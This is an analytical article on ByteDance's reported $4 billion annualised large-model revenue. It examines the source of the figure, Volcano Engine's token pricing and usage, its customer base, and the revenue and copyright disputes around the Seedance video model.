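# ByteDance's $4 billion in AI revenue, compared with Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and other Chinese rivals

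## What was reported in July 2026, and what an annualised figure means

On 30 July 2026, several Chinese news outlets reported that ByteDance, the Beijing company behind the video app TikTok, was earning revenue from its large AI models at a pace of $4 billion a year, more than all other Chinese model companies combined. The figure appeared in an announcement about a reorganisation of ByteDance's office software, without accounts or a breakdown. It has since become the usual figure for the size of ByteDance's AI business. ByteDance has not explained what it counted, which causes most of the difficulty in comparing it with its rivals.

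### ByteDance and what it sells

Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded ByteDance in 2012 in a rented apartment in Beijing. Their first success was Toutiao, a news aggregator. The short-video app Douyin followed in 2016, and its international counterpart, TikTok, a year later (Gordon, 2025, *China’s ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S*). Liang now runs the company. ByteDance is private and does not publish its financial results, so outsiders learn about its finances from leaks or from figures the company chooses to release.

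Doubao is the name of both ByteDance's chatbot and the family of models behind it. The chatbot dates from August 2023. According to research that Caixin (2026) cites, it had 382 million monthly users by June 2026, more than twice as many as Alibaba's Qwen app in second place. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, sells the same models to other companies. Lark, called Feishu in China, is workplace software for messages, documents and meetings. The July announcement split Lark, moving its product team to Doubao and its sales staff to Volcano Engine.

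AI models process text, images and video in small units called tokens, and sellers usually charge by the token. In late 2025, companies using ByteDance's basic model paid 2.6 yuan per million tokens, according to Gordon. A customer's software sends requests to the model and receives answers through a connection called an API. Selling access to models that run on the seller's computers is called model-as-a-service, or MaaS. The research firm IDC counted 1,944 trillion tokens in China's enterprise MaaS market in 2025, after a 16-fold rise in one year, according to Cheng in *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market*.

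AI compute rental is a separate business in which customers rent chips and servers to train or run their own models. Cloud companies often do both, so a single "AI revenue" figure doesn't show how much comes from each.

### Where the figure came from

The technology site DoNews published *字节跳动To B战略升级* at 10:00 on 30 July. In one sentence well down the article, 杨 (2026) reported that the annualised revenue of ByteDance's large-model business, based on average consumption in July, had reached $4 billion, more than the combined annualised revenue of the other model companies in China. Thirty-four minutes later, the newspaper National Business Daily published an identical sentence in *字节跳动调整AI业务组织 整合飞书、豆包与火山引擎To B能力* (李, 2026). The sentence opens with 据了解 ("it is understood"), which does not identify a source.

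The sentence appeared a third time at 10:48, in *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (2026) on 财新网, the Chinese website of the business publisher Caixin. Caixin's reporter explained the abbreviation ARR slightly differently and changed the opening words to 据字节跳动 ("according to ByteDance").

Three newsrooms published the same odd phrase, "on the basis of average consumption in July", within fifty minutes, so ByteDance very probably sent them the text. Caixin also reported in its English summary that ByteDance disclosed the number itself.

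*ByteDance quietly makes $4bn a year from AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the South China Morning Post, which had seen an internal memo on the reorganisation, made a more modest comparison. The newspaper described the sum as the largest that any Chinese company had publicly claimed, which readers can check against other companies' published claims. Anyone claiming that ByteDance earns more than all its rivals combined has to know what those rivals earn, and ByteDance did not name the companies it had added up.

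So the number has one source, however many outlets carried it. That is no reason to think it false, but ByteDance is trying to win business customers, which gives it a strong incentive to choose a flattering month and a generous definition of AI revenue. It has published no accounts that would let anyone check either choice.

Some later coverage was less precise than the sentence that circulated on the morning of 30 July, which gave neither a year's income nor a forecast. *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026), published on 31 July, accurately called the figure a run rate. The Next Web wrote that ByteDance "now makes about $4bn a year", which treats one month's pace as a year's income. Semafor called the figure an annual revenue "projection", which treats it as a forecast.

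### From one month to a year

At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, $4 billion is RMB27.2 billion, the conversion that 虎嗅网's *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事* (2026) also gives. Dividing by twelve gives about RMB2.3 billion, or $333 million, for July. ByteDance measured only that month's revenue, and the $4 billion is that amount multiplied by twelve.

The abbreviation ARR has two meanings. In subscription software it usually stands for annual *recurring* revenue, which is income from contracts that renew unless the customer cancels. Caixin explains the July figure as annualised revenue run rate, which does not imply renewal. This is the safer reading because much of what ByteDance sells is metered use, and a customer who finds a cheaper model can move its traffic and spending there at any time.

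The length of the period matters too. By industry custom, a month is the shortest reasonable period to annualise, and a quarter is steadier, according to 东方财富网's *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据 AI办公进入实战期* (2026). ByteDance's July figure just meets that standard, but Tencent has used a shorter period. Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* reports that in November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, put the annualised revenue of WorkBuddy, an AI office assistant, at more than $500 million, based on the latest seven days of sales. Seven days at that pace is less than $10 million in actual sales.

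Annualised revenue can differ widely from actual revenue for the year. Suppose a company sells RMB10 million of model use in January, and its monthly sales then rise by RMB15 million each month, reaching RMB100 million in July. Its annualised revenue, based on July's sales, is RMB1,200 million, but its actual sales from January to July total RMB385 million. Its revenue for the calendar year will depend on sales in the remaining five months.

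| August to December | Sales in the calendar year | Share of July's annualised figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sales keep rising by RMB15 million a month | RMB1,110 million | 93% |
| Sales stay at July's level | RMB885 million | 74% |
| A price war halves sales from August | RMB635 million | 53% |

Even in the first row, where growth never stops, revenue for the year falls short of the annualised figure, which is RMB1,200 million in every row, because the weak early months count as much as the strong late ones. To reach that total, the company would have to average RMB163 million a month from August on. A fast-growing business can exceed that average, in which case the annualised July figure would be too low as a guide to the year.

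There is some evidence about ByteDance's full-year revenue, but it covers only part of the business. KrASIA, citing the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reported that Volcano Engine took in about RMB1.5 billion from MaaS in 2025, and that in April 2026 it raised its target for the year to RMB15 billion. That target is a little over half of July's annualised figure, and it looks low given July's sales. Six months at July's pace would bring in RMB13.6 billion, leaving only RMB1.4 billion for January to June. Yet according to the same report, ByteDance's video model alone was earning more than RMB1 billion a month. Either Volcano Engine was far ahead of its April target by the summer, or the $4 billion includes more than MaaS, or both.

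If the whole large-model business earned RMB6 billion in the first half (a guess, for illustration) and then held July's pace, its 2026 revenue would be about RMB20 billion. That would still be far more than in 2025, but over a quarter less than the RMB27.2 billion in the headlines.

### What ByteDance may have counted

In a long commentary on the figure on 1 August, the business site 虎嗅网 notes that ByteDance had never before given a figure for its large-model revenue and that it gave no breakdown. The July sentence uses the word "consumption" (消耗), which is not an accounting term. It could mean revenue, which is what outside customers owe a company, or it could mean the quantity of model use with a price assigned to it.

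The difference could be large because ByteDance uses its own models heavily. The July reports also state that Doubao models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day by June. Tan Dai, who heads Volcano Engine, has said that this count includes internal use and the Doubao app, according to 虎嗅网. If the $4 billion covered the same traffic, a good part of it would be payments between ByteDance's own units.

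ByteDance does not seem to have valued all its own use at outside prices and counted the result as revenue. At 180 trillion tokens a day, a year's traffic is about 66,000 trillion tokens. 虎嗅网 priced all of it at 0.5 to 1 yuan per million tokens, the low end of what outside customers pay, and got RMB33 billion to RMB66 billion. Even the bottom of that range is above RMB27.2 billion. ByteDance could still have included some internal use, or all of it at a low internal rate, and nothing it has published rules this out.

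It is also unclear from the July reports whether the figure is before or after discounts. If a customer uses tokens with a list price of 100 yuan and covers 30 yuan of that with a voucher, its consumption is 100 yuan but ByteDance's revenue is 70 yuan. Chinese technology companies have offered many such incentives, and Semafor describes years in which they gave away technology, shopping vouchers and even cash to win users.

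It is also unclear which products belong to the "large-model business". Lark is the obvious doubtful case, since the figure came out with the news of its break-up. The new sales organisation under Tan sells both MaaS and ordinary cloud software, but July's revenue came before that organisation. Lark's paid AI features could reasonably count as large-model revenue, but it would be strange to include its plain subscriptions for messaging and documents.

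It is less clear whether the $4 billion includes compute rental. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) attributes $4 billion to ByteDance and adds that the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba also cover cloud computing and other related businesses. If that is right, the number is much broader than the July wording suggests. But the article names no source for the estimate and appeared in November, more than three months after ByteDance's own statement, so it is a reason for caution rather than firm evidence. The phrase "large-model business" suggests selling models rather than renting servers, and would not normally cover revenue from a customer who rents Volcano Engine's chips to train its own model.

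### The figure beside ByteDance's total, and what came later

The $4 billion is a small share of ByteDance's total revenue. Revenue in the first half of 2026 rose about 30% from a year earlier, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, which cites three people with knowledge of the results. 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元* gives the amounts from that report as about $120 billion for the half-year and about $200 billion for all of 2025. The $4 billion is 1.7% of the half-year figure doubled to $240 billion, and 2% of 2025's revenue. Douyin is still the company's largest source of income.

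No newer total had appeared by early December 2026, and the EconoTimes article shows that the July figure was still in use in November. Since July, ByteDance and people close to it have released information only about individual products. According to TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026), a Chinese report said on 3 November that half of the revenue from Seedance, ByteDance's video-generation model, came from overseas, but it didn't give the amount.

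The only new figure came on 18 November, when ByteDance announced that Doubao Work, an AI office assistant launched on 25 August, had passed RMB2 billion in ARR from business customers (李, 2026, *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元*). Yicai Global converts this to about $300 million, or about 7% of the July total, which predates the product.

It would be wrong to add the two figures to get $4.3 billion. ByteDance built Doubao Work out of Doubao and Lark, and some of its customers may already have been paying for one or the other. The reports of the November figure do not give the period that ByteDance annualised, and they describe ARR as recurring revenue, whereas Caixin described the July figure as a run rate. There is also no figure for how the rest of the business has changed since the summer.

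## Selling model use by the token through Volcano Engine

Most of the $4 billion probably comes from companies that pay Volcano Engine for each token they use. ByteDance has published no split, but 虎嗅网 estimated from public reports that consumers account for less than a tenth. Tan Dai, Volcano Engine's president, said in June that Seedance made up more than half of the MaaS business (Cheng, *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*). Tan expects language models to be the larger market in the long run. It is also easier to trace how a customer's request to a language model becomes revenue for ByteDance.

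### From a request to revenue

Suppose an online retailer wants a Doubao model to answer its customers' questions. Its developers open an account on Volcano Ark, where Volcano Engine hosts its models, and receive a key that identifies them. CloudWeGo's developer documentation page *ChatModel* describes a ready-made connector to Ark, so they need to write little code. Whenever a shopper asks a question, the retailer's software sends it to Ark with standing instructions and the shop's returns policy. Ark breaks the text into tokens, runs the model and sends back an answer. It counts input and output tokens separately because they have different prices.

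Volcano Engine launched its flagship text model, Doubao 2.1 Pro, on 23 June 2026. The list price was RMB6 per million input tokens and RMB30 per million output tokens, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Output costs more because the model produces it one token at a time but can process many input tokens at once. Input that Ark still holds in a cache from recent requests costs RMB1.2 per million tokens. The retailer's instructions and returns policy are the same in every request, so most of its input can qualify for the lower price.

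| Part of one request | Tokens | RMB per million tokens | Cost in RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2,000 | 6 | 0.0120 |
| Cached input | 8,000 | 1.2 | 0.0096 |
| Output | 500 | 30 | 0.0150 |
| Total | 10,500 | | 0.0366 |

A million such questions would use 10.5 billion tokens and cost RMB36,600, or about $5,400. That averages about RMB3.5 per million tokens, well below the RMB6 list price for input.

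The amount Volcano Engine bills the retailer for this use, after any discount, is revenue. If Douyin, ByteDance's own video app, sent Ark the same million requests, the token count would also rise by 10.5 billion, but any payment would pass between ByteDance units and cancel out in the group's accounts.

The cache matters even more for agents, programs that use a model to carry out a long task step by step. An agent typically sends the task's history back to the model at every step, so nearly all its input is repeated. 张's *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线* gives a combined cost of RMB1.96 per million tokens for Doubao 2.1 Pro in coding and agent work. A mix of 89% cached input, 10% new input and 1% output would cost RMB1.97, so the figure is believable for such work. It would be far too low for a customer who asks short, unrelated questions and wants long answers.

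### Price cuts, then price rises

Volcano Engine became known in this market for its low prices. In 2024 it charged RMB0.8 per million tokens. *专业版发布* (巨潮WAVE, 2026) credits that price with reshaping what Chinese companies charged for their models. The entry price for input was still RMB0.8 in mid-2025, but flagship prices have risen steeply since then.

| Model | When | Input, RMB per million tokens | Output, RMB per million tokens |
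|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.6 | Mid-2025 | 0.8 | 2 to 8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | Before 23 June 2026 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | Before 23 June 2026 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | Before 23 June 2026 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | From 23 June 2026 | 6 | 30 |
| Doubao 2.1 Turbo | From 23 June 2026 | 3 | 15 |

The older prices come from weaker sources. The version 1.6 prices are from a reseller's page, OhMyGPT's *ark doubao seed 1.6 250615*, and the version 2.0 prices are from a third-party list at token-plan.pages.dev. Both sets apply to short requests. The 2.1 Turbo prices are calculated from 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型2.1 Pro发布* (2026), which says Turbo costs half as much as Pro.

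On these numbers, the flagship's input price rose by 88% from version 2.0 to 2.1, and by 650% from mid-2025. The increase since mid-2025 was smaller for customers with long documents. Doubao 1.6 cost RMB2.4 for input and RMB24 for output on the longest requests, whereas version 2.1 Pro seems to have one price for every length, so their input price rose by 150% and their output price by 25%.

Despite raising some prices, Volcano Engine still offered cheap models and new discounts. The third-party list included models from several earlier generations, so a company with an undemanding task could stay on a cheap one. Headlines collected in DoNews' *火山引擎* report a coding model in November 2025 with a claimed 62.7% cut in costs and a discounted package for programmers, followed by a savings plan in December. When it raised prices in June, Volcano Engine claimed that the overall cost of using Doubao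 2.1 Pro was almost 80% below that of Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic.

Tan attributes the price rise to better models, and says prices were low in 2024 because the models weren't worth more. He told 36Kr that he doesn't work backwards from a profit margin. His rule of thumb is that a customer must gain at least two or three times what it costs to switch. Tan is defending his own company's price rise, but his account fits what happened elsewhere in the market. Zhipu, a Beijing model start-up, raised its API prices three times in the first half of 2026, according to 巨潮WAVE, and MiniMax, Kimi and Alibaba Cloud limited free use or changed how they charged. DeepSeek instead made a temporary discount on its V4-Pro model permanent, leaving customers with a cheap alternative that limits how far Volcano Engine can raise prices.

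### Why 180 trillion tokens a day is not a measure of sales

Doubao models processed 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024 and more than 180 trillion a day by June 2026, a 1,500-fold increase, according to *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (李, 2026). The daily total passed 100 trillion in late March 2026 and 120 trillion by 2 April, then rose by half in less than three months. Cheng's article gives the same 50% increase but dates it from the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the March figure. The increase was probably measured from April.

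As Tan has said, the 180 trillion daily tokens include use by the Doubao app and ByteDance's other products, as well as sales to outside customers. Annualised revenue of RMB27.2 billion is about RMB75 million a day, which comes to RMB0.41 per million tokens when spread over all 180 trillion, including those ByteDance uses itself.

That is about a fifteenth of the price of new input to Doubao 2.1 Pro, a third of the price of cached input, and a fifth of the RMB1.96 that Volcano Engine quotes for coding and agent work. The only lower price in the table is for input to Seed 2.0 Mini. Discounts and heavy use of small models could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. It is more likely that nobody outside ByteDance pays for most of the tokens.

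Outside companies in China may have accounted for about 15% of ByteDance's tokens in 2025. Volcano Engine had 49.5% of the 1,944 trillion tokens that IDC counted in China's enterprise MaaS market that year, which is about 962 trillion, or 2.6 trillion a day. Volcano Engine describes ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026 as more than a tenfold rise in one year, so the total in the middle of 2025 must have been below 18 trillion a day. The estimate compares a yearly average with a mid-year total and leaves out sales abroad, so the true share could easily have been 10% or 20%.

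The same data allow a rough estimate of what those companies paid. Dividing Volcano Engine's reported 2025 MaaS revenue of about RMB1.5 billion by 962 trillion tokens gives RMB1.56 per million. That is nearly four times the average of RMB0.41 and, as expected, falls between the input and output prices of Doubao 1.6. If outside customers still used 15% of the tokens in July 2026, revenue would have been about RMB2.8 per million of their tokens, again within the range of list prices. ByteDance could therefore have reached $4 billion on outside sales alone, without putting a price on its own traffic, though this does not prove that it counted that way.

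Video raises the average revenue per token, because Seedance 2.0 cost RMB46 per million tokens when Volcano Engine published its API price in March. At that price, Seedance could bring in half of the RMB27.2 billion from about 0.8 trillion tokens a day, less than 0.5% of the total. If it did, text and everything else would have earned only about RMB0.2 per million tokens.

Two years ago, Tan mainly talked about token consumption, and some competitors objected that it was not a fundamental measure. When asked in June which number mattered most, he said "token revenue", but did not give a figure.

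### A target of RMB15 billion and a pace of RMB27 billion

The public figures for Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue all trace back to one Chinese outlet, 36Kr, whose account Cheng gives in English in *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth*. Volcano Engine ended 2025 with a 2026 target of RMB10 billion, then raised it almost every month, to RMB15 billion in April. The April target is ten times its 2025 MaaS revenue, which matches the top of Tan's estimate that the whole market is growing fivefold to tenfold a year.

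When 36Kr asked Tan about the RMB15 billion in June, he would not discuss specific numbers. He said Volcano Engine would certainly meet the target it had set at the start of the year, and that it had since raised that target. It is unclear whether he meant the increase 36Kr had already reported or a further one, and ByteDance has published no figure for either.

The April target looks low beside July's pace partly because the early months of 2026 were weak. Volcano Engine spent at least two months on copyright protection before opening Seedance 2.0 to API customers in April, and Doubao 2.1 Pro did not come out until the last week of June. If the first half brought in RMB6 billion, the guess used earlier for the whole large-model business, Volcano Engine would need RMB1.5 billion a month from July to December to reach its April target. That is about two-thirds of July's total of about RMB2.3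 billion.

That leaves about RMB0.8 billion of July's revenue unexplained. Some of it could have come from products outside MaaS, such as Doubao subscriptions or Lark's AI features, but RMB0.8 billion is a third of the total, more than the consumer share in 虎嗅网's split, and Lark's AI income is unknown. More likely, sales had overtaken the April target. Cheng says that each year Tan sets a goal his team thinks is too difficult, and Volcano Engine raises it when it starts to look achievable by the middle of the year. The April target is therefore a poor forecast for December.

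Tan's remarks also set a loose upper limit on MaaS revenue just before July. In late June he said that Seedance 2.0's income was not as high as rumoured, according to the headline of 第一财经's *火山引擎谭待：Seedance2.0收入没有传言那么高* (2026). If he meant the reports of more than RMB1 billion a month, and if Seedance was more than half of MaaS, then MaaS was earning less than RMB2 billion a month. Reaching July's RMB2.3 billion would take at least 13% more. MaaS could have grown that much in a month, since Volcano Engine had just released a more expensive flagship and daily token use had been growing at about 16% a month since April, but the extra revenue could also have come from outside MaaS.

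### Who buys the tokens

More than 1.1 million companies and individuals use Volcano Ark, according to 凤凰网科技. Most must be small. Volcano Engine prefers to talk about its largest customers. More than 200 companies had each used over one trillion tokens by June, twice as many companies as in December. 证券时报 describes the trillion tokens as one year's use, but in Tan's interview the figure is a cumulative total, which would be easier to reach.

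At Volcano Engine's own combined price of RMB1.96 per million tokens for coding and agents, a trillion tokens costs just under RMB2 million, or about $290,000. Two hundred customers each using exactly that many would bring in RMB392 million, or 1.4% of July's annualised figure, so some of them must use many times more or spend heavily on video. Volcano Engine has not shown how its revenue is spread among them, so outsiders can't tell whether it depends on a few very large accounts.

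The largest customers come from industries including the internet, manufacturing, finance and carmaking, according to 证券时报. 虎嗅网 mentions phone makers, banks and carmakers. Some customers use the models in their own operations, and others build them into products they sell. The office-software maker WPS and the game-development platform Unity have built Doubao 2.1 into their products, 张 reports, and the computer maker Lenovo built an earlier Doubao model into its desktop assistant in 2024. Volcano Engine's revenue from such products depends on how often people use their AI features.

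Selling to companies outside the technology industry is harder. Tan says that China has few strong software suppliers that could turn an API into something an ordinary business can use, and that many companies believe in AI without knowing where to apply it. Volcano Engine therefore sends engineers to work alongside these customers, which costs money before it leads to any token sales. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, seems willing to pay for it. He told the June conference that MaaS was becoming one of ByteDance's basic businesses, according to 杨, and in September he promised more investment in the enterprise market.

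Carmakers are the only group with a separate revenue estimate. IDC tracked AI systems for car cockpits as a separate market for the first time in its figures for the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026). These systems let a driver talk to the car to find a route, change the temperature or play music. IDC counted development software, MaaS, applications and operating services, but not screens, chips or other hardware. Volcano Engine led the RMB710 million market with a 45% share, ahead of Alibaba.

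Its share is worth about RMB320 million for six months, or RMB53 million a month, which is a little over 2% of July's revenue. That overstates token sales, because IDC counts more than MaaS. Volcano Engine has said that Doubao is in more than seven million cars from 50 brands, and Tesla began adding it to cars in China in July. Spread over seven million cars, RMB320 million is about RMB46 per car for the half-year, or somewhat more if fewer cars had Doubao at the time. Carmakers pay according to use, so a car whose owner never talks to Doubao earns Volcano Engine very little. IDC expects the market to reach RMB1.66 billion in 2026 and RMB4.71 billion in 2030. If Volcano Engine kept its 45% share, it would earn about RMB2.1 billion from cars in 2030, less than ByteDance says it earned from its entire large-model business in July 2026.

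Tan says that almost none of the 100 companies that had passed a trillion tokens by December have left. That is encouraging for ByteDance, but a company can remain a customer while sending most of its traffic elsewhere, and it can do so fairly easily. Ark accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, according to a developer guide from TanStack, a maker of programming tools. A company that has written its software for one supplier can often try another with few changes. Tan accepts that shallow uses, such as helping programmers write code faster, create little loyalty, but he expects customers to stay once a model is part of their security or production systems. He argues that the same thing happened in cloud computing, where renting out servers created no loyalty until suppliers added other products. The comparison is reasonable, but most of Volcano Engine's large customers have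 not been buying at this scale for long enough to test it.

### Sales outside China

ByteDance sells its models abroad through BytePlus, which it set up in the same year as Volcano Engine. It has not published BytePlus's revenue. The text models it sells abroad seem to be much the same as those in China. TanStack's guide lists a BytePlus model named "dola-seed-2-1-turbo-260628", whose version number matches Doubao 2.1 Turbo's. According to DoNews, Doubao's traffic came mainly from China as of March, but use abroad was growing quickly.

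Video is the exception, as Tan said in June that overseas markets provided almost half of Seedance's business. If Seedance made up a little over half of MaaS revenue, overseas video sales were about a quarter of it. At July's pace, that would be roughly $1 billion a year, assuming that nearly all of the $4 billion was MaaS. Some of this money may come from Chinese companies. Tan names the advertising group WPP as an overseas customer, but he also says that many Chinese makers of creative tools are expanding abroad with Volcano Engine's encouragement, and he does not say whether their spending counts as domestic or overseas.

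## Selling AI video through Seedance

Seedance generates short video clips with matching sound. Users describe a scene in words and can add pictures, footage or recordings for the model to follow. ByteDance released version 2.0 in China in early February 2026. By early June, Chinese media were reporting that it had brought in more than RMB1 billion in one month, which would make it the largest known part of the $4 billion.

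### What a second of video costs

In early March, Volcano Engine priced new video at RMB46 per million tokens and editing existing video at RMB28. A 15-second clip uses about 308,880 tokens, according to TechNode (2026), so a new one costs RMB14.21, or about RMB0.95 a second, which most reports round to RMB1.

A retailer that uses Doubao 2.1 Pro to answer shoppers' questions might pay RMB0.0366 for each answer. Volcano Engine would have to sell 388 of those answers to earn as much as it does from one clip, because the clip uses 29 times as many tokens and each token costs 13 times as much on average.

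Customers pay this because filming costs far more. Tan Dai gave 36Kr the example of an advertisement that costs RMB100 a second to shoot but a few yuan a second to make with Seedance, Cheng reports in *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*. Wang Xiaoshu, founder of a short-drama distributor, told 36Kr that a drama of about 100 minutes costs RMB500,000 to RMB1 million to film, but RMB50,000 to RMB100,000 to make with AI. Generating the whole drama once would cost about RMB5,700, so the rest of the AI budget presumably goes on rejected takes, staff and other tools.

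Volcano Engine has since added three versions.

| Version | Announced or released | RMB per second at 720p |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | Price announced March 2026 | 0.95 |
| Seedance 2.0 mini | June 2026 | 0.5 |
| Seedance 2.5 | API opened August 2026 | 1.5 |
| Seedance 2.5 flash | November 2026 | 0.99 |

The mini price comes from 钛媒体's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.0 mini，API将于近期上线*. 杨 (2026), in *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 flash 视频模型*, gives the flash price and says it is about 34% below that of the flagship, Seedance 2.5, which puts the flagship at RMB1.5. Volcano Engine describes flash as better overall than Seedance 2.0, so customers can now get better video than they could last spring for almost the same price. The flagship costs over 50% more than Seedance 2.0 and generates clips of up to 30 seconds. Its API opened on 7 August, according to 第一财经's *火山引擎上线Seedance 2.5 API服务* (2026), too late to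 add to July's revenue.

### How solid the RMB1 billion is

The monthly figure comes from a 36Kr report, which Cheng relays in English and DoNews carried on 3 June. 虎嗅网 attributes the same figure to another Chinese outlet, LatePost, along with an annual pace of about $2 billion and a gross margin of 70%. The monthly and annual amounts do not quite match, since RMB1 billion a month is about $1.76 billion a year. It is also unclear whether 36Kr and LatePost had separate sources.

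Tan, the only named insider to comment, said on 23 June that all the Seedance revenue figures in circulation were wrong, and too high. 第一财经 reported his denial alongside rumours that Seedance made RMB33 million to RMB40 million a day, and that makers of short dramas and animated comics paid RMB40 million of that. Both rumours could be true only if those customers supplied practically all the revenue, but Tan said dramas were a small part of Seedance's use, which also included manufacturing, self-driving cars and robotics.

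The short-drama figure also looks too high compared with what producers reportedly earn from ByteDance. An industry insider told 36Kr that makers of AI dramas were receiving at least RMB300 million a month in revenue shared by ByteDance's platforms. Spending RMB40 million a day would come to RMB1.2 billion a month, four times that minimum. Producers have other income and may spend money before they earn it, but they could not sustain that level of spending for long.

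Tan's denial weakens the RMB1 billion estimate but doesn't disprove it, because he gave no figure of his own. He also had a commercial reason to play down Seedance's income, since customers tend to ask for discounts when they hear that a supplier is earning a lot.

The margin is even less certain. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, which here are mostly the costs of running the model. It excludes the cost of training. LatePost's figure of 70% implies a cost of about RMB0.28 for each second of video. AI practitioners told 36Kr they estimated 90%, which implies less than RMB0.10. Tan said the profit was not actually that high. A high margin is believable because, according to one entrepreneur who spoke to 36Kr, video generation needs less memory bandwidth than language models do and can run on cheaper Chinese chips. But ByteDance has not confirmed the 70% figure.

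### Seedance's share of the $4 billion

At RMB1 billion a month, Seedance would earn RMB12 billion a year, or 44% of ByteDance's $4 billion (RMB27.2 billion) in AI revenue. That share is accurate only if ByteDance counted all of Seedance's revenue in the $4 billion and sales held steady from the spring into July.

| Seedance revenue in July | Annualised | Share of RMB27.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| RMB0.8 billion | RMB9.6 billion | 35% |
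| RMB1 billion | RMB12 billion | 44% |
| RMB1.13 billion | RMB13.6 billion | 50% |
| RMB1.4 billion | RMB16.8 billion | 62% |

The first row is a guess at what Tan meant by "too high". The third matches the reported pace of $2 billion a year. The last adds one month's growth at nearly 40%, the rate a person close to Volcano Engine gave 36Kr for daily token use. Sales could also have slowed in July, as customers waited for version 2.5 or moved to the half-price mini.

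Tan said Seedance made up more than half of MaaS revenue this year. That fits the 44% figure if at least 12% of the $4 billion came from outside MaaS. If nearly all of the $4 billion was MaaS revenue, Seedance's share of the total was probably above 50%. A share between 40% and 55% seems reasonable, though nobody outside ByteDance can narrow the range further.

The first condition is hard to judge because ByteDance's own businesses also use Seedance. According to 36Kr, those businesses, including the video editor CapCut and the short-drama app Hongguo, get no discount, so they apparently pay for it, or at least ByteDance records a charge in its internal books. If the RMB1 billion includes those charges, Seedance's external revenue was lower. ByteDance would also count revenue from the same video twice if it added a CapCut user's subscription to what CapCut paid for the clip.

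### Creative apps and RMB10 million contracts

Seedance's first revenue came from consumers. Around the Lunar New Year, ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to Doubao, CapCut and its creative app Jimeng, called Dreamina in English. Users waited up to ten hours for a clip of 12 to 15 seconds, and Jimeng began selling places nearer the front of the queue. A strategy employee at a large company estimated Jimeng's revenue at RMB140 million in March and RMB210 million to RMB220 million in April, almost all of it from Seedance. At April's rate, Jimeng would earn about RMB2.6 billion a year, just under a tenth of the $4 billion. Some of its subscribers are probably professionals rather than consumers.

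Business customers came later. When Volcano Engine announced its price in March, only ByteDance and a first group of invited companies could use the model, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026). The API opened to companies and individuals on 14 April, but customers had to commit at least RMB10 million a year in advance to get the full version. That version could handle many requests at once and show real people who had licensed their likenesses. Both features matter to a company turning out dramas with actors' faces.

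Volcano Engine had never attached such a condition to its models. Zhou Zhipeng, a co-founder of the production company Small Design, hesitated because the contract would tie him to one model for a year. He signed because he feared rivals would release their dramas first, and he expected to spend RMB20 million to RMB30 million a year. Some companies paid RMB50 million at once, and smaller ones tried to pool their orders to reach the minimum.

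These advance payments could distort the monthly figure. If a hundred customers each paid the minimum in the same month, the total would be RMB1 billion, even if they used little of it until the autumn. ByteDance based its July figure on consumption, which should avoid this problem, but it is unclear whether 36Kr's figure includes money when customers pay or when they generate the video.

Some of the demand also depends on ByteDance's other businesses. This year Hongguo began giving AI dramas more support, with higher revenue-sharing multipliers than live-action dramas get. Producers responded by stopping most of their live-action projects and buying Seedance. They also pay Douyin to promote their dramas, and Douyin's advertising arm encourages large clients to make more advertisements with AI. If ByteDance cut what it pays producers, many could afford less Seedance.

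### Copyright complaints and sales abroad

Disney and Paramount Skydance sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters within days of the Chinese launch. Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) reports that users had been sharing clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants, and that ByteDance promised safeguards against copying famous characters and celebrities. ByteDance then put the global launch on hold, according to Osawa and Liu's *ByteDance Suspends Launch of Video AI Model After Copyright Disputes With Hollywood*.

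Overseas sales of Seedance 2.0 began on 26 March, when CapCut started offering the model in Africa and some other regions, with strict copyright limits (CnTechPost, *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes overseas after Hollywood copyright clash*, 2026). The copyright dispute with Hollywood delayed API sales abroad until April, but ByteDance lost little business to OpenAI, a major rival, which announced in March that it was closing its own video model, Sora. CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026) presents the wider launch as an attempt to win Sora's business.

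CapCut gives Seedance an unusually large audience of 736 million monthly mobile users, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Developers can also use Seedance through other companies, such as Cloudflare, an American internet-services company that offers Seedance 2.5 on its platform.

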